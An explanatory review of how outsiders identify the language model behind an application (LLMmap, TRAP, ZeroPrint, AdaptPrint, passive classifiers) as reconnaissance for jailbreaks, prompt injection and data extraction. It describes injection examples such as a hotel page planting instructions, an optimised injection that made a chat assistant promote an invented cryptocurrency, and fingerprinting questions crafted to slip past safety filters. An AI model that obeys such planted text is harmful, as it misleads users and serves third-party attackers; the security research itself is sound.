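# Identifying the language model behind an application as a first step towards jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction

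## The application, the model behind it and the three attacks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next, then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Training one from scratch is expensive, so most companies that want a language model in a product use one that another company made. Customer-service assistants, coding tools and search pages that write summaries often work this way. The company behind the product may not say which model it chose, and it may invent a name for the assistant. An outsider can often identify the model anyway by questioning the assistant or watching how it behaves. Security researchers call this fingerprinting and treat it as the scouting stage of an attack, because someone who knows the model can study its weaknesses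 elsewhere before attacking the product.

### What sits between the user and the model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a few general-purpose models support a wide range of applications, which are often built by one organisation on a model trained by another.

The company that builds the product uses either an open-weight model or a closed one. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Much of the security literature calls these models "open-source". A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, stays on its vendor's servers, and customers send it text and get text back through a programming interface.

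The form of release also determines what an attacker can do. White-box access means having the model's parameters, which lets an attacker compute gradients. These show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a particular answer, so the attacker can use them to search for an input that produces the answer they want. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading the answers. Many cases fall in between. Some interfaces, for example, also return the probability of each word, which gives an attacker more information. A visitor to a website has only black-box access to its assistant, but if the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the visitor can get white-box access to that model once they know its name.

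Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its help page. The airline writes a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation to set the model's role, its tone and what it should avoid. The airline also chooses sampling settings. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. One setting, called temperature, controls how often the software picks an unlikely word. When a customer asks about baggage, the application may search the airline's documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It may also add a template that prompts the model to reason step by step. A separate filter may check the customer's message or the model's answer. If the model's output can trigger actions, such as rebooking a flight, the assistant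 is an agent. The airline may also train the model further on its own transcripts, which changes the model's parameters and produces a derivative of the base model.

Most of these layers reach the model as one stream of text. NIST traces many of these applications' security problems to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs text typed into a form as a database command.

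### Jailbreak, prompt injection, data extraction

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a model might decline to write an insulting poem about a named politician, then write it if the user asks for it as a scene in a play. The harm in that case is slight, but when the refused material is dangerous, most of the harm falls on the people the user means to hurt, and some on the company whose name appears with the answer.

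Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. For example, a visitor tells the airline's assistant to forget about flights and help with algebra homework. The assistant does so, and the airline pays for the usage. The attack can do more harm when the application is an agent, since NIST notes that a user may be able to manipulate the calls an agent makes to other software and so compromise the systems behind it.

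In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in something the model reads. For example, a hotel adds a line to its web page that tells language models to describe it as the best in town. When a customer asks the airline's assistant where to stay, the application retrieves the page and the assistant presents the advertisement as its own recommendation. The customer typed nothing unusual and sees no sign of an attack. NIST notes that the attacker in these cases is a third party and the victim is often the application's user.

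Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections overlap, and NIST classes both as direct prompting attacks. Roughly, a jailbreak defeats restrictions that the model's developer trained into it, so it can target a model on its own, while a prompt injection needs an application whose instructions it can override.

Data extraction means getting a model to reveal information that its developer or the application's operator did not intend to release. The information can come from the training data. NIST cites researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model a single sentence and letting it continue. This harms the publisher or, when the memorised text is a telephone number or an address, a person who may never have used the application. The information can also come from the application, as when a customer asks the airline's assistant to repeat its instructions and it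 prints the system prompt. This harms the airline, which may regard its prompt as a trade secret.

### Reconnaissance

In computer security, reconnaissance means learning about a system before trying to break into it. The classic example is operating-system fingerprinting, and the classic tool for it is Nmap, a free network-mapping program that has identified operating systems since 1998. Nmap sends up to 16 small messages, or probes, to a machine. The probes exploit ambiguities in the internet's technical standards, which programmers of different systems have resolved differently. For instance, every packet of data carries a counter that drops by one at each router. Most systems start that counter at 32, 60, 64, 128 or 255, and Nmap can infer the starting value from the value that arrives. It combines dozens of such details into a fingerprint and compares it with a database of known systems.

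According to Nmap's *Remote OS Detection*, a chapter of the program's manual, identifying a machine's operating system helps an attacker decide which weaknesses are worth trying. If the machine runs Solaris 10 (a Unix operating system), for example, the attacker can rule out a flaw that may affect Solaris 7 to 9. The attacker can also fit the exploit to the target, since a badly fitted one can crash the service and leave no second attempt. The manual recommends the same scan to administrators, who can use it to find their own unpatched machines before attackers do.

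Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, applied operating-system fingerprinting to language models and named their tool after Nmap. Like operating systems, different models react differently to the same unusual input. An operating system nearly always gives the same reply to a probe, so the reply can be looked up, but a model's reply varies with chance and with everything the application adds around the model. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on many replies, and it identified the correct model version among 42 about 95% of the time after eight questions.

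Another difference is that a failed jailbreak rarely crashes anything, which makes reconnaissance less pressing. The model usually refuses, and the attacker can try again, at least until the operator notices or limits the number of messages. Attackers therefore have less need to identify the model before they start, but knowing it lets them use fewer attempts and make most of them where the operator cannot see them.

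MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, now lists model identification in its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The entry, *Discover AI Model Family*, covers both reading the documentation and sending carefully constructed inputs to identify the model, so that attackers can tailor their attack. MITRE groups it under Discovery, which means learning about a system before deciding how to act.

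### The outsider's problem, stated formally

Pasquini and colleagues write the attacker's situation as a single relation. The attacker sends a query q to the application, which they treat as an oracle O, and receives an output o:

O(q) = o, where o ~ s(LLM_v(q))

LLM_v is the underlying model, and v is its exact version, a dated release such as "gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09" rather than just "GPT-4". The prompting configuration s comprises the sampling settings, the system prompt, and any retrieval or reasoning templates. The sign ~ means that the output o is a random draw. The notation is a shorthand, since a system prompt changes the model's input and a sampling setting changes how words are chosen, but it captures the attacker's difficulty. The attacker wants to identify v in as few queries as possible, but knows neither v nor s and sees only their combined effect. If an assistant always answers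 in two short sentences, for example, the model may be terse, or the system prompt may require short answers.

They also assume that the attacker learns only what the text of o reveals, and that the application keeps no memory between queries. The second assumption loses little generality, because an attacker can often open a new conversation for each question if the assistant has a memory. No stage requires access to the model's parameters, so the setting covers both open-weight and closed models.

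Identifying the model behind a real application can be easier than this because, as MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* mentions, logs and metadata may reveal details of the model. Other features make it harder. The relation has no term for a filter that blocks or rewrites answers, and an application that sends simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model has no single v to find. Further training also complicates identification because it alters LLM_v itself, and Pasquini and colleagues expect heavy retraining to leave a model that no longer resembles its base.

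This is active fingerprinting, because the outsider chooses the questions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) contrast it with passive fingerprinting, where the outsider only observes answers to questions that someone else controls. They call fingerprinting blind when the outsider sees only the effects of the answers, such as the requests an agent sends to a server. As a defense, they built decoy services to attract attacking agents and used them to identify which of 15 models was driving an agent, with an average accuracy of 90%.

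Model owners use the word fingerprinting for a different task, proving that a copy of a model is theirs. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, describe the usual method, in which the owner trains secret pairs of questions and answers into a model before sharing it, and later puts those questions to a suspected copy through its public interface. They planted 24,576 such pairs in one Llama model. An attacker trying to identify the model behind an application has planted no pairs. Some owners also plant nothing and rely on a model's natural traits, which is similar enough to the attacker's task that a survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), lists LLMmap among the methods of verifying ownership. *iSeal* (2025) objects that anyone with access to the interface can derive these traits, so several parties could claim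 the same model. An outsider can identify the model behind an application for the same reason.

### From the name of the model to the attack

The attacker identifies the model behind the application, obtains a copy of it or an account with its vendor, prepares the attack with that copy or account, and only then attacks the application.

In the *LLMmap* paper, Pasquini and colleagues ran the whole chain once, on a simulated target on their own machines. They set up HuggingChat, an open-source chat interface that can search the web, with Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi-3-mini and a randomly chosen system prompt. Acting as an attacker who did not know the model, they typed eight questions into the interface, and the tool ranked the correct version first. They then used the gradients of a local copy of Phi-3-mini to optimise a piece of text that would make this model obey any instruction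 accompanying it. They put the text on a web page about a subject the victim was likely to search for. When the interface retrieved the page, the assistant began to recommend an invented cryptocurrency. This was one success on one small model, and the paper refers to earlier work for the comparison with untailored injections. The test shows that the steps fit together, and that the attacker used the application only to ask the eight questions and deliver the injected text.

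If the model is closed, the second step changes. The attacker cannot download GPT-4o, for example, but can buy access to it from OpenAI and refine an attack there by trial and error, without the application's operator seeing any of it. Pasquini and colleagues add that vendors' interfaces typically don't limit the number of prompts. That claim is too broad as a general rule, since the measures NIST lists for those who deploy models include query limits, activity logs and bans on suspicious users. An attacker who also wants to avoid the vendor can prepare the attack on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

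Identifying the model is not an attack in itself. After the eight questions, the assistant works as before and no data has left it, but the attacker knows more about which model it runs on. The attacker starts with a prior, a list of the models that the application might run on with a probability for each. The answers turn this into a posterior, in which most of the probability may sit on one model. The attacker then uses the posterior as the prior for the next attack, to choose which of the many known techniques to try first and which model to practise on.

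Opinions differ on how much identifying the model helps an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues hold that prompt injections succeed significantly more often when the attacker knows the model's version. The practitioners Mello (2026) interviewed for a security company's blog post, *LLMmap puts its finger on ML attacks*, were more divided. David Lindner of Contrast Security called fingerprinting a critical early step. Noah Stone of the security company GreyNoise said that in many documented cases, prompt injection and training data extraction work even when the attacker doesn't know which model is running. He thought the knowledge mattered most in attacks on agents, where familiarity with a model's behavior helps an attacker get it to use its tools. Carl Vincent of Straiker compared a model that reveals its identity to a web server that discloses its version number, which penetration testers usually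 grade as a minor finding. But he added that few companies know their models well enough to judge what they are revealing.

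## Identifying the model by questioning it

The obvious way to find out which model an application runs on is to ask it, and sometimes that works. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked several models who they were and who had designed them. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat answered correctly. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, however, gave its name as BlenderBot 3.0, an older Meta chatbot, and OpenChat 3.5, an open-weight model, gave its name as GPT-4.

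Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, Falcon-40B named OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. This usually happens because developers trained the model on text that another model wrote, typically one of OpenAI's, and it picked up that model's description of itself. Correct answers are often too vague to be of much use, since a model may give its family, such as Llama, without the version or size. Only one of the models they tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version.

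The operator can also supply a false name. Gubri and colleagues wrote a system prompt telling GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo that they were Claude, made by Anthropic, and both then answered as Claude. They got Llama-2-70B-chat to answer as ChatGPT in the same way. Giving the assistant a brand name has much the same effect, even if the operator doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

A wrong name can still help to identify a model if the model gives it reliably. Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi, so the false answer distinguishes two models of the same family. Google's Gemma models decline the question in wording that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model. LLMmap therefore includes questions about identity, but it compares the replies with recorded behaviour, whether or not they are true.

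### What makes a good question

Gubri and colleagues also tried a question unrelated to identity, asking models to write a random string of four digits and collecting 10,000 answers. Two sizes of Vicuna and one of Guanaco, all open-weight chat models, wrote 1234 every time, so the answer could not distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always wrote 4529, a potential fingerprint, but its answer changed with the system prompt. It wrote 8273 with a prompt for a marketing assistant and 2341 with a Shakespeare-themed one.

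A useful question has to avoid both failures. Different models should answer it differently, a property that Pasquini and colleagues call inter-model discrepancy, and the same model should answer it in much the same way in any application, which they call intra-model consistency. They write each as an optimisation problem. As before, LLM_v is the model of version v and s is a prompting configuration. The function d measures how far apart two answers are, and E stands for an average. The question with the greatest discrepancy is

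q* = arg max_q E_{v,v′} [ d( LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q) ) ]

In words: take two model versions, put the same question q to both, measure the distance between their answers, and average over all such pairs. The best question has the largest average. The question with the greatest consistency is

q* = arg min_q E_{s,s′} [ d( s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)) ) ]

This measure compares two answers from the same model version in different configurations, and the best question gives the smallest average distance between the answers. A request for a poem scores badly because one model will write a different poem each time.

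An optimiser could in principle search for questions that satisfy both formulas, but it would have to work on many models at once. The researchers left this computationally demanding task for later. Instead, they wrote questions by hand and had ChatGPT produce similar ones, for a pool of about 50.

Some of these questions ask the model about itself, for example how much text its developer trained it on or when that text ends. Models often make up the answer, but the made-up answers differ between models. Other questions ask for help with something dangerous. Most models refuse, each in its own wording, and the refusal changes little between applications because the developer's safety training outweighs the system prompt. A third group covers topics on which developers have trained models to give a considered answer, such as whether climate change is real. A fourth consists of malformed questions,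 such as a greeting that switches between languages, where the language of the reply helps identify the model. Strings of random characters did poorly by themselves, although some weak questions improved the result when combined with others.

The researchers also wrapped some questions in prompt-injection text to remove the influence of the system prompt, so that the answers would reflect the underlying model's own behavior. Wrapping one identity question raised accuracy by 4%. Wrapping dangerous requests helped little, since the refusals were already stable.

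A greedy search narrowed the 50 candidate questions to eight. It starts with no questions, trains a classifier with each candidate added in turn, and keeps the one that raises accuracy most. It then repeats this with the remaining candidates. The final eight are two questions about identity, two about the model's training data, two on matters of settled opinion, one dangerous request and one greeting in mixed languages. Three of them include injection text.

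### Reading the answers

LLMmap identifies the model from the eight answers in several steps. An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. LLMmap joins the two lists for each question and compresses them to 384 numbers. A small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, then compares the eight compressed lists and condenses them into one, ignoring the order of the questions. Including the questions helps LLMmap cope when an attacker rephrases one to get past a block. The part that needs training has about 8 million parameters and takes up 30 MB, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

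In closed-set mode, one more layer uses the final list to score each of the 42 model versions that the classifier saw in training, and the classifier picks the version with the highest score. It can't identify any other model.

In open-set mode, the final list is the model's signature. During training, the network sees pairs of answer sets and learns to place them close together if they came from the same model under different configurations, and far apart if they came from different models. To identify the model behind an application, LLMmap computes the application's signature and looks for the closest one in a database. When a developer releases a new model, anyone can ask it the eight questions under several configurations, average the signatures and add the result to the database without retraining the network. Nmap's database of operating systems grows in much the same way.

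### How accurate it is

Pasquini and colleagues trained and tested LLMmap on simulated applications. They chose 36 open-weight models, mostly by number of downloads, and added three closed models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each simulated application combined a model with a temperature, a repetition penalty, one of 60 system prompts and sometimes a template for retrieval or step-by-step reasoning. Four out of five used no such template, which the researchers thought was realistic at the time. For training, they collected answers from 75 configurations of each model, a total of 3,150 simulated applications.

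A system prompt or retrieval template that appeared in training could not appear in the test, even in a new combination. Otherwise, a classifier could do well by memorizing how a particular model sounds when told to act as, say, a fitness coach.

The closed-set classifier identified the correct version out of 42 about 90% of the time with three questions and 95% with eight, after which the gains levelled off. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The classifier even distinguished two releases of Phi-3-medium that differ only in how much text they can take in at once. Its accuracy was 90% or higher for every version except Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it identified about 85% of the time and mostly confused with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a derivative by Abacus.AI.

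Two other sets of eight questions, chosen by the same greedy search, did respectably but less well. One came from GPT-4o, which was asked to write questions that would tell models apart, and the other from a public collection of everyday instructions. Answers to almost any question therefore help identify a model, though well-chosen questions identify it faster.

Open-set mode is less accurate, identifying 91% of applications when the network had trained on the model in question. To test it on new models, the researchers left each of the 42 models out of training in turn, then added its signature to the database. Accuracy fell to 81%. It was 82% in the same test on ten models that had played no part in designing the questions. Including earlier models from the same family in training made almost no difference. Most errors were again confusions between related models, and accuracy was lowest,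 at 75%, for the small Llama-3.2-1B.

The 81% is the more relevant figure for an attacker some months after the tool's release, because by then many applications will run on models that the network never saw in training. It applies only if someone has added the new model to the database. Otherwise the nearest signature will belong to the wrong model, so the researchers trained a second classifier to detect this from the pattern of distances. It was right 82% of the time in a test where half of the models were missing from the database.

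### Models that someone has trained further

The confusion between Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Smaug raises the question of how much additional training a fingerprint survives. In an appendix, Pasquini and colleagues computed signatures for five derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct published by others, using 25 configurations for each, and measured how far each signature had moved from the base model's.

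The signature shifted least in an "abliterated" version, altered to remove its refusals. It now answers dangerous requests, but its other answers are largely the same as before. The signature shifted most in a version trained on medical text. That version named OpenAI as its maker, although every Llama model in the researchers' tests had correctly named Meta or Llama. It still refused dangerous requests, but in different wording. The other three derivatives, one trained to use software tools, one on puzzles and one on general text, fell in between. The researchers conclude that broad retraining blurs a fingerprint more than a narrow change does, because it affects the answers to every kind of question. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one base model. The researchers report distances between signatures but not how often LLMmap would have named the right base.

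Other researchers have built tests for exactly this relationship. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask whether a model g is a derivative of a model f. They send both models the same T short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and compare only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which the tokens match:

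μ = (1/T) Σ_j 1[ f(x_j) = g(x_j) ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the two models give the same token for prompt x_j and 0 if they don't. No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models can agree often. In one collection, the most similar pair of models gave the same token 64% of the time. The test therefore also compares g with a set of control models, and identifies f as the parent only if g matches f significantly more often than it matches any control. A statistical correction keeps the overall risk of a chance finding at 5% however many controls there are.

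They tried this on several hundred derivatives in two collections from Hugging Face, a site where people share open-weight models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parent-child links that the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real links. Using more prompts let the test detect fainter links, but also made it count ordinary resemblance as descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. In the collection with many specialised models, more than 90% of the reported links were false when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. If all the controls are general-purpose, any two medical models look related.

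Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500, with similar results, by choosing those on which known models disagree most. An auditor with direct access to a model can easily send 500 prompts, but a visitor to an airline's help page who sent that many would stand out. The researchers tested models of at most 4 billion parameters on their own machine and assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. *Stemma* (2026) defines the problem in a way that fits applications better, because it counts the system prompt and other settings as part of the suspect system. Its method needs the source model's probabilities for each next token, but only text from the suspect. It also assumes that no one has adapted the suspect to evade the test.

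### Checking a single suspect

Someone who already suspects a particular model can test whether the application runs on it. Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP for this task. They again ask for a random string of digits, but they add a suffix of seemingly meaningless text, which they have optimised on a copy of the suspected model until it answers with a number chosen in advance. Other models are unlikely to give that number, so if the application does, it almost certainly runs on the suspected model.

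TRAP optimises the suffix with a technique developed for jailbreaks, where the attacker wants a suffix that works on as many models as possible. TRAP needs one that works on only a single model, so the test relies on the suffix failing to transfer to others. The main danger is that the suffix hints at the number, for instance by containing part of it in words, so that any model could guess it. The researchers therefore barred digits and several hundred related words from the suffix, which cut the false alarm rate for Llama-2-7B-chat from 3.8% to 0.1%.

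With four-digit numbers, TRAP recognised Llama-2-7B-chat in 95% of attempts, Vicuna-7B in 97% and Guanaco-7B in 100%, and its false-alarm rate was at most 0.2%. It needs only one message. When a suffix worked on a 7-billion-parameter model, the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model never gave the chosen number. Gubri and colleagues found that an older approach, which collects ordinary answers and measures the probability the suspected model assigns to them, needed much longer answers and nearly always did worse.

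TRAP worked well under ordinary changes in temperature, but some system prompts made it fail. A filter that rejects improbable text could also block its suffix. TRAP requires the suspected model's parameters, so a vendor can use it to look for its own closed model, but an outsider can use it only for open-weight models. It would make sense for an attacker to use TRAP as a second step, after a tool such as LLMmap has produced a likely candidate.

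### Choosing questions automatically

Each question gives the operator a chance to notice the probing, so attackers would like to ask fewer. *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to choose the questions for LLMmap. A language model wrote a pool of 50 questions, and a program built sets from it one question at a time. After each attempt, the program received a reward that rose with the accuracy of a classifier trained on that set and generally fell with the number of questions. The program settled on a set of three.

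In the final evaluation, the three chosen questions identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 of 180 (82.2%) for three questions picked at random from the same pool. Much of the difference came from one model, SmolLM2, which the chosen questions identified in 13 of 20 attempts and the random ones in 5.

The result shows that the choice of questions matters, but not that three questions can now replace eight. Kurian and colleagues tested nine small open-weight models, compared with LLMmap's 42, and varied only the sampling settings, keeping the system prompt fixed and using no retrieval. In these easier conditions, LLMmap's own method was right in 178 of 180 attempts. Kurian and colleagues also test a defence that rewrites the model's answers.

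A different proposal is to change what the questioner looks at. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, start from the observation that people who can inspect a model's parameters identify it almost perfectly, while people who see only its answers do much worse. They trace the gap to the way a neural network computes. A single unit in the network produces

Y = f(WX + K)

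where X is the input, W and K are parameters and f is a non-linear function that tends to compress information. By the time W has passed through f, the output Y shows less of it. The gradient, D = W f′(WX + K), which measures how the output changes when the input changes a little, shows more. Under simplifying assumptions they prove that D carries at least four times as much information about W as Y does, in the sense of Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. The proof covers one unit, and they extend the conclusion to whole models by analogy.

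An outsider can't compute the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input, but can estimate it. ZeroPrint sends the model a question and versions of it with some words replaced by synonyms, then records how much the answers change. The pattern of changes serves as the model's fingerprint.

### AdaptPrint and the models of 2026

LLMmap and ZeroPrint both send every application the same questions. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue in *AdaptPrint* that this makes them easy to block. They ran LLMmap's eight questions through filters that an operator can install. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged three of them as prompt injection, and a jailbreak detector from OpenAI flagged four. A filter for off-topic messages, which they set up for 18 assistants, rejected 133 of the 144 combinations of question and assistant. For example, a question about climate change is off-topic for a shopping assistant.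 The off-topic filter also rejected most of ZeroPrint's questions, which concern programming.

Their other objection is that a system prompt much longer than the question can shape the answer more than the question does. Comparing that answer with a candidate model's answer under a neutral prompt may then mislead. AdaptPrint works around this by using the application's own answer as material for further comparison.

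An auxiliary language model first writes a question on the application's subject, such as a product comparison with fixed trade-offs, so that a model's answer is likely to follow a single stable line. The attacker sends it and records the answer. AdaptPrint then tests every candidate model in three ways:

- It puts the same question to the candidate and compares the two answers.
- It gives the candidate the opening part of the application's answer, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with what the application actually wrote. It does this from three different starting points and drops the worst match.
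- It sends the application a follow-up question about its answer, gives the candidate the whole conversation so far, and compares the replies.

The hidden system prompt influences the opening part of the answer, so the candidate model receives some of that influence even if nobody knows what the prompt says. A model is also more likely than other models to continue its own text as it originally did. As a preliminary check, Li and colleagues had four open-weight models score one another's answers, and the model that had written an answer generally gave it the highest probability.

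AdaptPrint scores the similarity of two texts by averaging two measures. One uses an embedding model to compare their meaning. The other, Jaccard similarity, compares their wording by dividing the number of short word sequences found in both texts by the number found in either. AdaptPrint picks the candidate model with the highest total score.

The test used 27 candidate models, several of them from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, Google's Gemma 4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Twelve of the 27 took turns as the hidden model, each tested with 18 system prompts, for a total of 216 cases. Starting from one question, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 56 to 66% of cases, depending on the question. With three starting questions, which means six messages to the application, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and in the top five in 92.1%. A shortlist of five is useful to an attacker,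 who can prepare an attack for each model.

In the same test, LLMmap ranked the right model first in only 36.6% of cases and ZeroPrint in 48.1%, using a reference library that Li and colleagues had built from answers under a single general-purpose system prompt. With a library built from answers under many system prompts, LLMmap rose to 57.4%, ZeroPrint to 78.2% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%. These higher figures were measured on a reduced list of only 12 candidate models, so some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer wrong answers available.

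Even the better of LLMmap's two scores is well below the 81% that its makers reported for models left out of training. The newer models, the longer system prompts and the different way of building the library could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The comparison also comes from the makers of a rival tool. Still, it suggests that an attacker who uses LLMmap off the shelf on current models should not expect 95% accuracy.

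AdaptPrint did worst on MiMo-V2.5, which tends to write long answers. The extra words lower its Jaccard score even when an answer covers everything in the other text. Replacing the measure with one that ignores the extra words solved 13 of the 18 MiMo cases, but applying it to all models lowered overall accuracy to 32.4%. AdaptPrint also needs a threshold for cases where the right model isn't among the candidates, so it accepts its top choice only if that choice beats the runner-up by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more unknown models but also discards more correct identifications.

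Li and colleagues also tried two derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one trained on medical text and the other on reasoning, code and mathematics. Their makers had used LoRA, a kind of further training that takes little compute, leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small number of new ones. Across six sampling settings for each derivative, the base model ranked first in 8 of 12 trials and in the top five in 11. That is encouraging for an attacker, though LoRA usually changes a model less than full retraining does.

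None of the 27 candidate models is from Anthropic, and the OpenAI models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of the 2026 candidates are small and fast, which makes them plausible choices for a customer-service assistant, but the test did not measure accuracy on the largest closed models of 2026.

Nearly all the figures for these methods come from models that the researchers ran themselves or reached through a vendor's interface, with system prompts they supplied. Pasquini and colleagues deliberately avoided using LLMmap on any application outside their control, and they ran even their attack on HuggingChat on their own machines. Li and colleagues ran the only live test, using AdaptPrint on a chatbot for Python programmers on Poe, a public platform that hosts assistants. They sent it two messages and correctly identified the model as GPT-4o mini. They chose this chatbot because its page already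 disclosed the model, so they could check the result without exposing anything. This single success shows that the method can work on a live service, but not how often it does.

Live services that route questions to different models remain a problem, because Li and colleagues assume that the model stays the same while they question it. They expect two consecutive messages on the same subject to usually reach the same model, but they have not tested this.

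## Identifying the model without questioning it

An outsider can often find out which model an application runs on without sending it any special questions. Sometimes the company has published the name. If it hasn't, an observer can look for clues in the application's ordinary answers, its network traffic or an agent's actions. These methods give the operator little to detect. For example, the filters that Li and colleagues used to block LLMmap's questions would not block a customer's ordinary question about baggage.

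### Published names and leaked names

Some companies name the model in their marketing, in their documentation or on the product's page, as the Poe chatbot's page did. They may leave out the version, though, and can switch models later without updating the page.

Some companies have to disclose the model they use. Since 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers public generative AI services, has told operators to show their model's name and registration number in a prominent place or on the product's page. This reveals less if the operator has registered a derivative model under its own brand name. Licences can also require disclosure. The Chinese company Moonshot AI requires products built on its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to credit the model prominently once their revenue passes $20 million a month.

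In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its launch post didn't mention Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5. According to the Financial Express article *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer called Fynn inspected responses from Cursor's API within hours of the release and found an internal model name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was essentially Kimi K2.5 with extra training.

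Both companies confirmed it. Moonshot said in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

Fynn only had to look at data that Cursor's interface was already sending out. The method would have failed if Cursor had used a neutral internal name, but it worked despite heavy retraining, which makes a model harder to recognise from its answers. Only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, according to a Cursor vice president quoted in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026). Cursor did the rest of the training itself. The discovery pointed outsiders to a base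 model that anyone can download, but the parameters of Composer 2 stayed private.

When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it disclosed that it had again started from Kimi K2.5. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the spread of Chinese models through American companies. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor had told the committees it would explore phasing out open-weight models from China. If Cursor does phase them out, an attacker who learned the base model in March will have to identify its replacement.

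Attackers leak the names of their models too. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model as DeepSeek from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed.

### Ordinary answers

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to summarize customer reviews. Visitors can read the summaries but can't question the model, so tools such as LLMmap don't work. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) studied passive fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from its outputs alone. They call this dynamic fingerprinting.

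In one study, researchers gave 5,000 everyday requests, such as questions, summaries and coding tasks, to 14 models and trained a text classifier to tell which model had written each answer. They then simulated 1,000 applications with new system prompts and asked each one questions suited to its purpose. For example, they might ask a language tutor for tips on improving one's English. The classifier identified the right model 70.8% of the time from one answer, 78.8% from five and 79.4% from ten.

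Bhardwaj and Mishra also trained their own version of LLMmap on the same 14 models, and it reached 74.4% with ten questions. That is well below the 95% in the original paper, possibly because they wrote new system prompts and tested at higher temperatures than they had used in training. They then combined the two methods:

P_final(M_k) = α P_static(M_k) + (1 − α) P_dynamic(M_k)

P_static(M_k) is the probability that LLMmap assigns to candidate model M_k, and P_dynamic(M_k) is the probability from the classifier based on ordinary answers. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. The combination identified the model correctly 80.5% of the time with one answer of each kind and 86.5% with ten. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, so an attacker who can send a few questions still gains from classifying ordinary answers.

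The classifier identified families more reliably than versions. Bhardwaj and Mishra report results for eight families, such as Claude, Llama and GPT, and the classifier scored above its overall 79.4% in each, probably because it often confused two versions of the same family. It was right every time for Claude and Gemini, and weakest on Mixtral (84%) and Qwen (87%). Pasquini and colleagues review work by Sun and colleagues that distinguished five vendors with 97% accuracy from the text of their models' answers. An attacker may need the exact version, but knowing the family shortens the list of candidates.

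Bhardwaj and Mishra did not test their method on the kinds of application that motivate it, which is an important weakness. Those applications send easy and hard requests to different models, or pass one model's output through another program before anyone sees it. Each of their simulated applications used a single model, and the classifier received its answers directly.

An outsider who can hold a conversation with an assistant has more control, because they can choose the subject. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, used a small language model as a "detective" that held ordinary conversations with other assistants on 70 subjects, mostly customer support and negotiation. The detective never asked which model it was talking to and sent no odd text that a person reading the conversation might notice.

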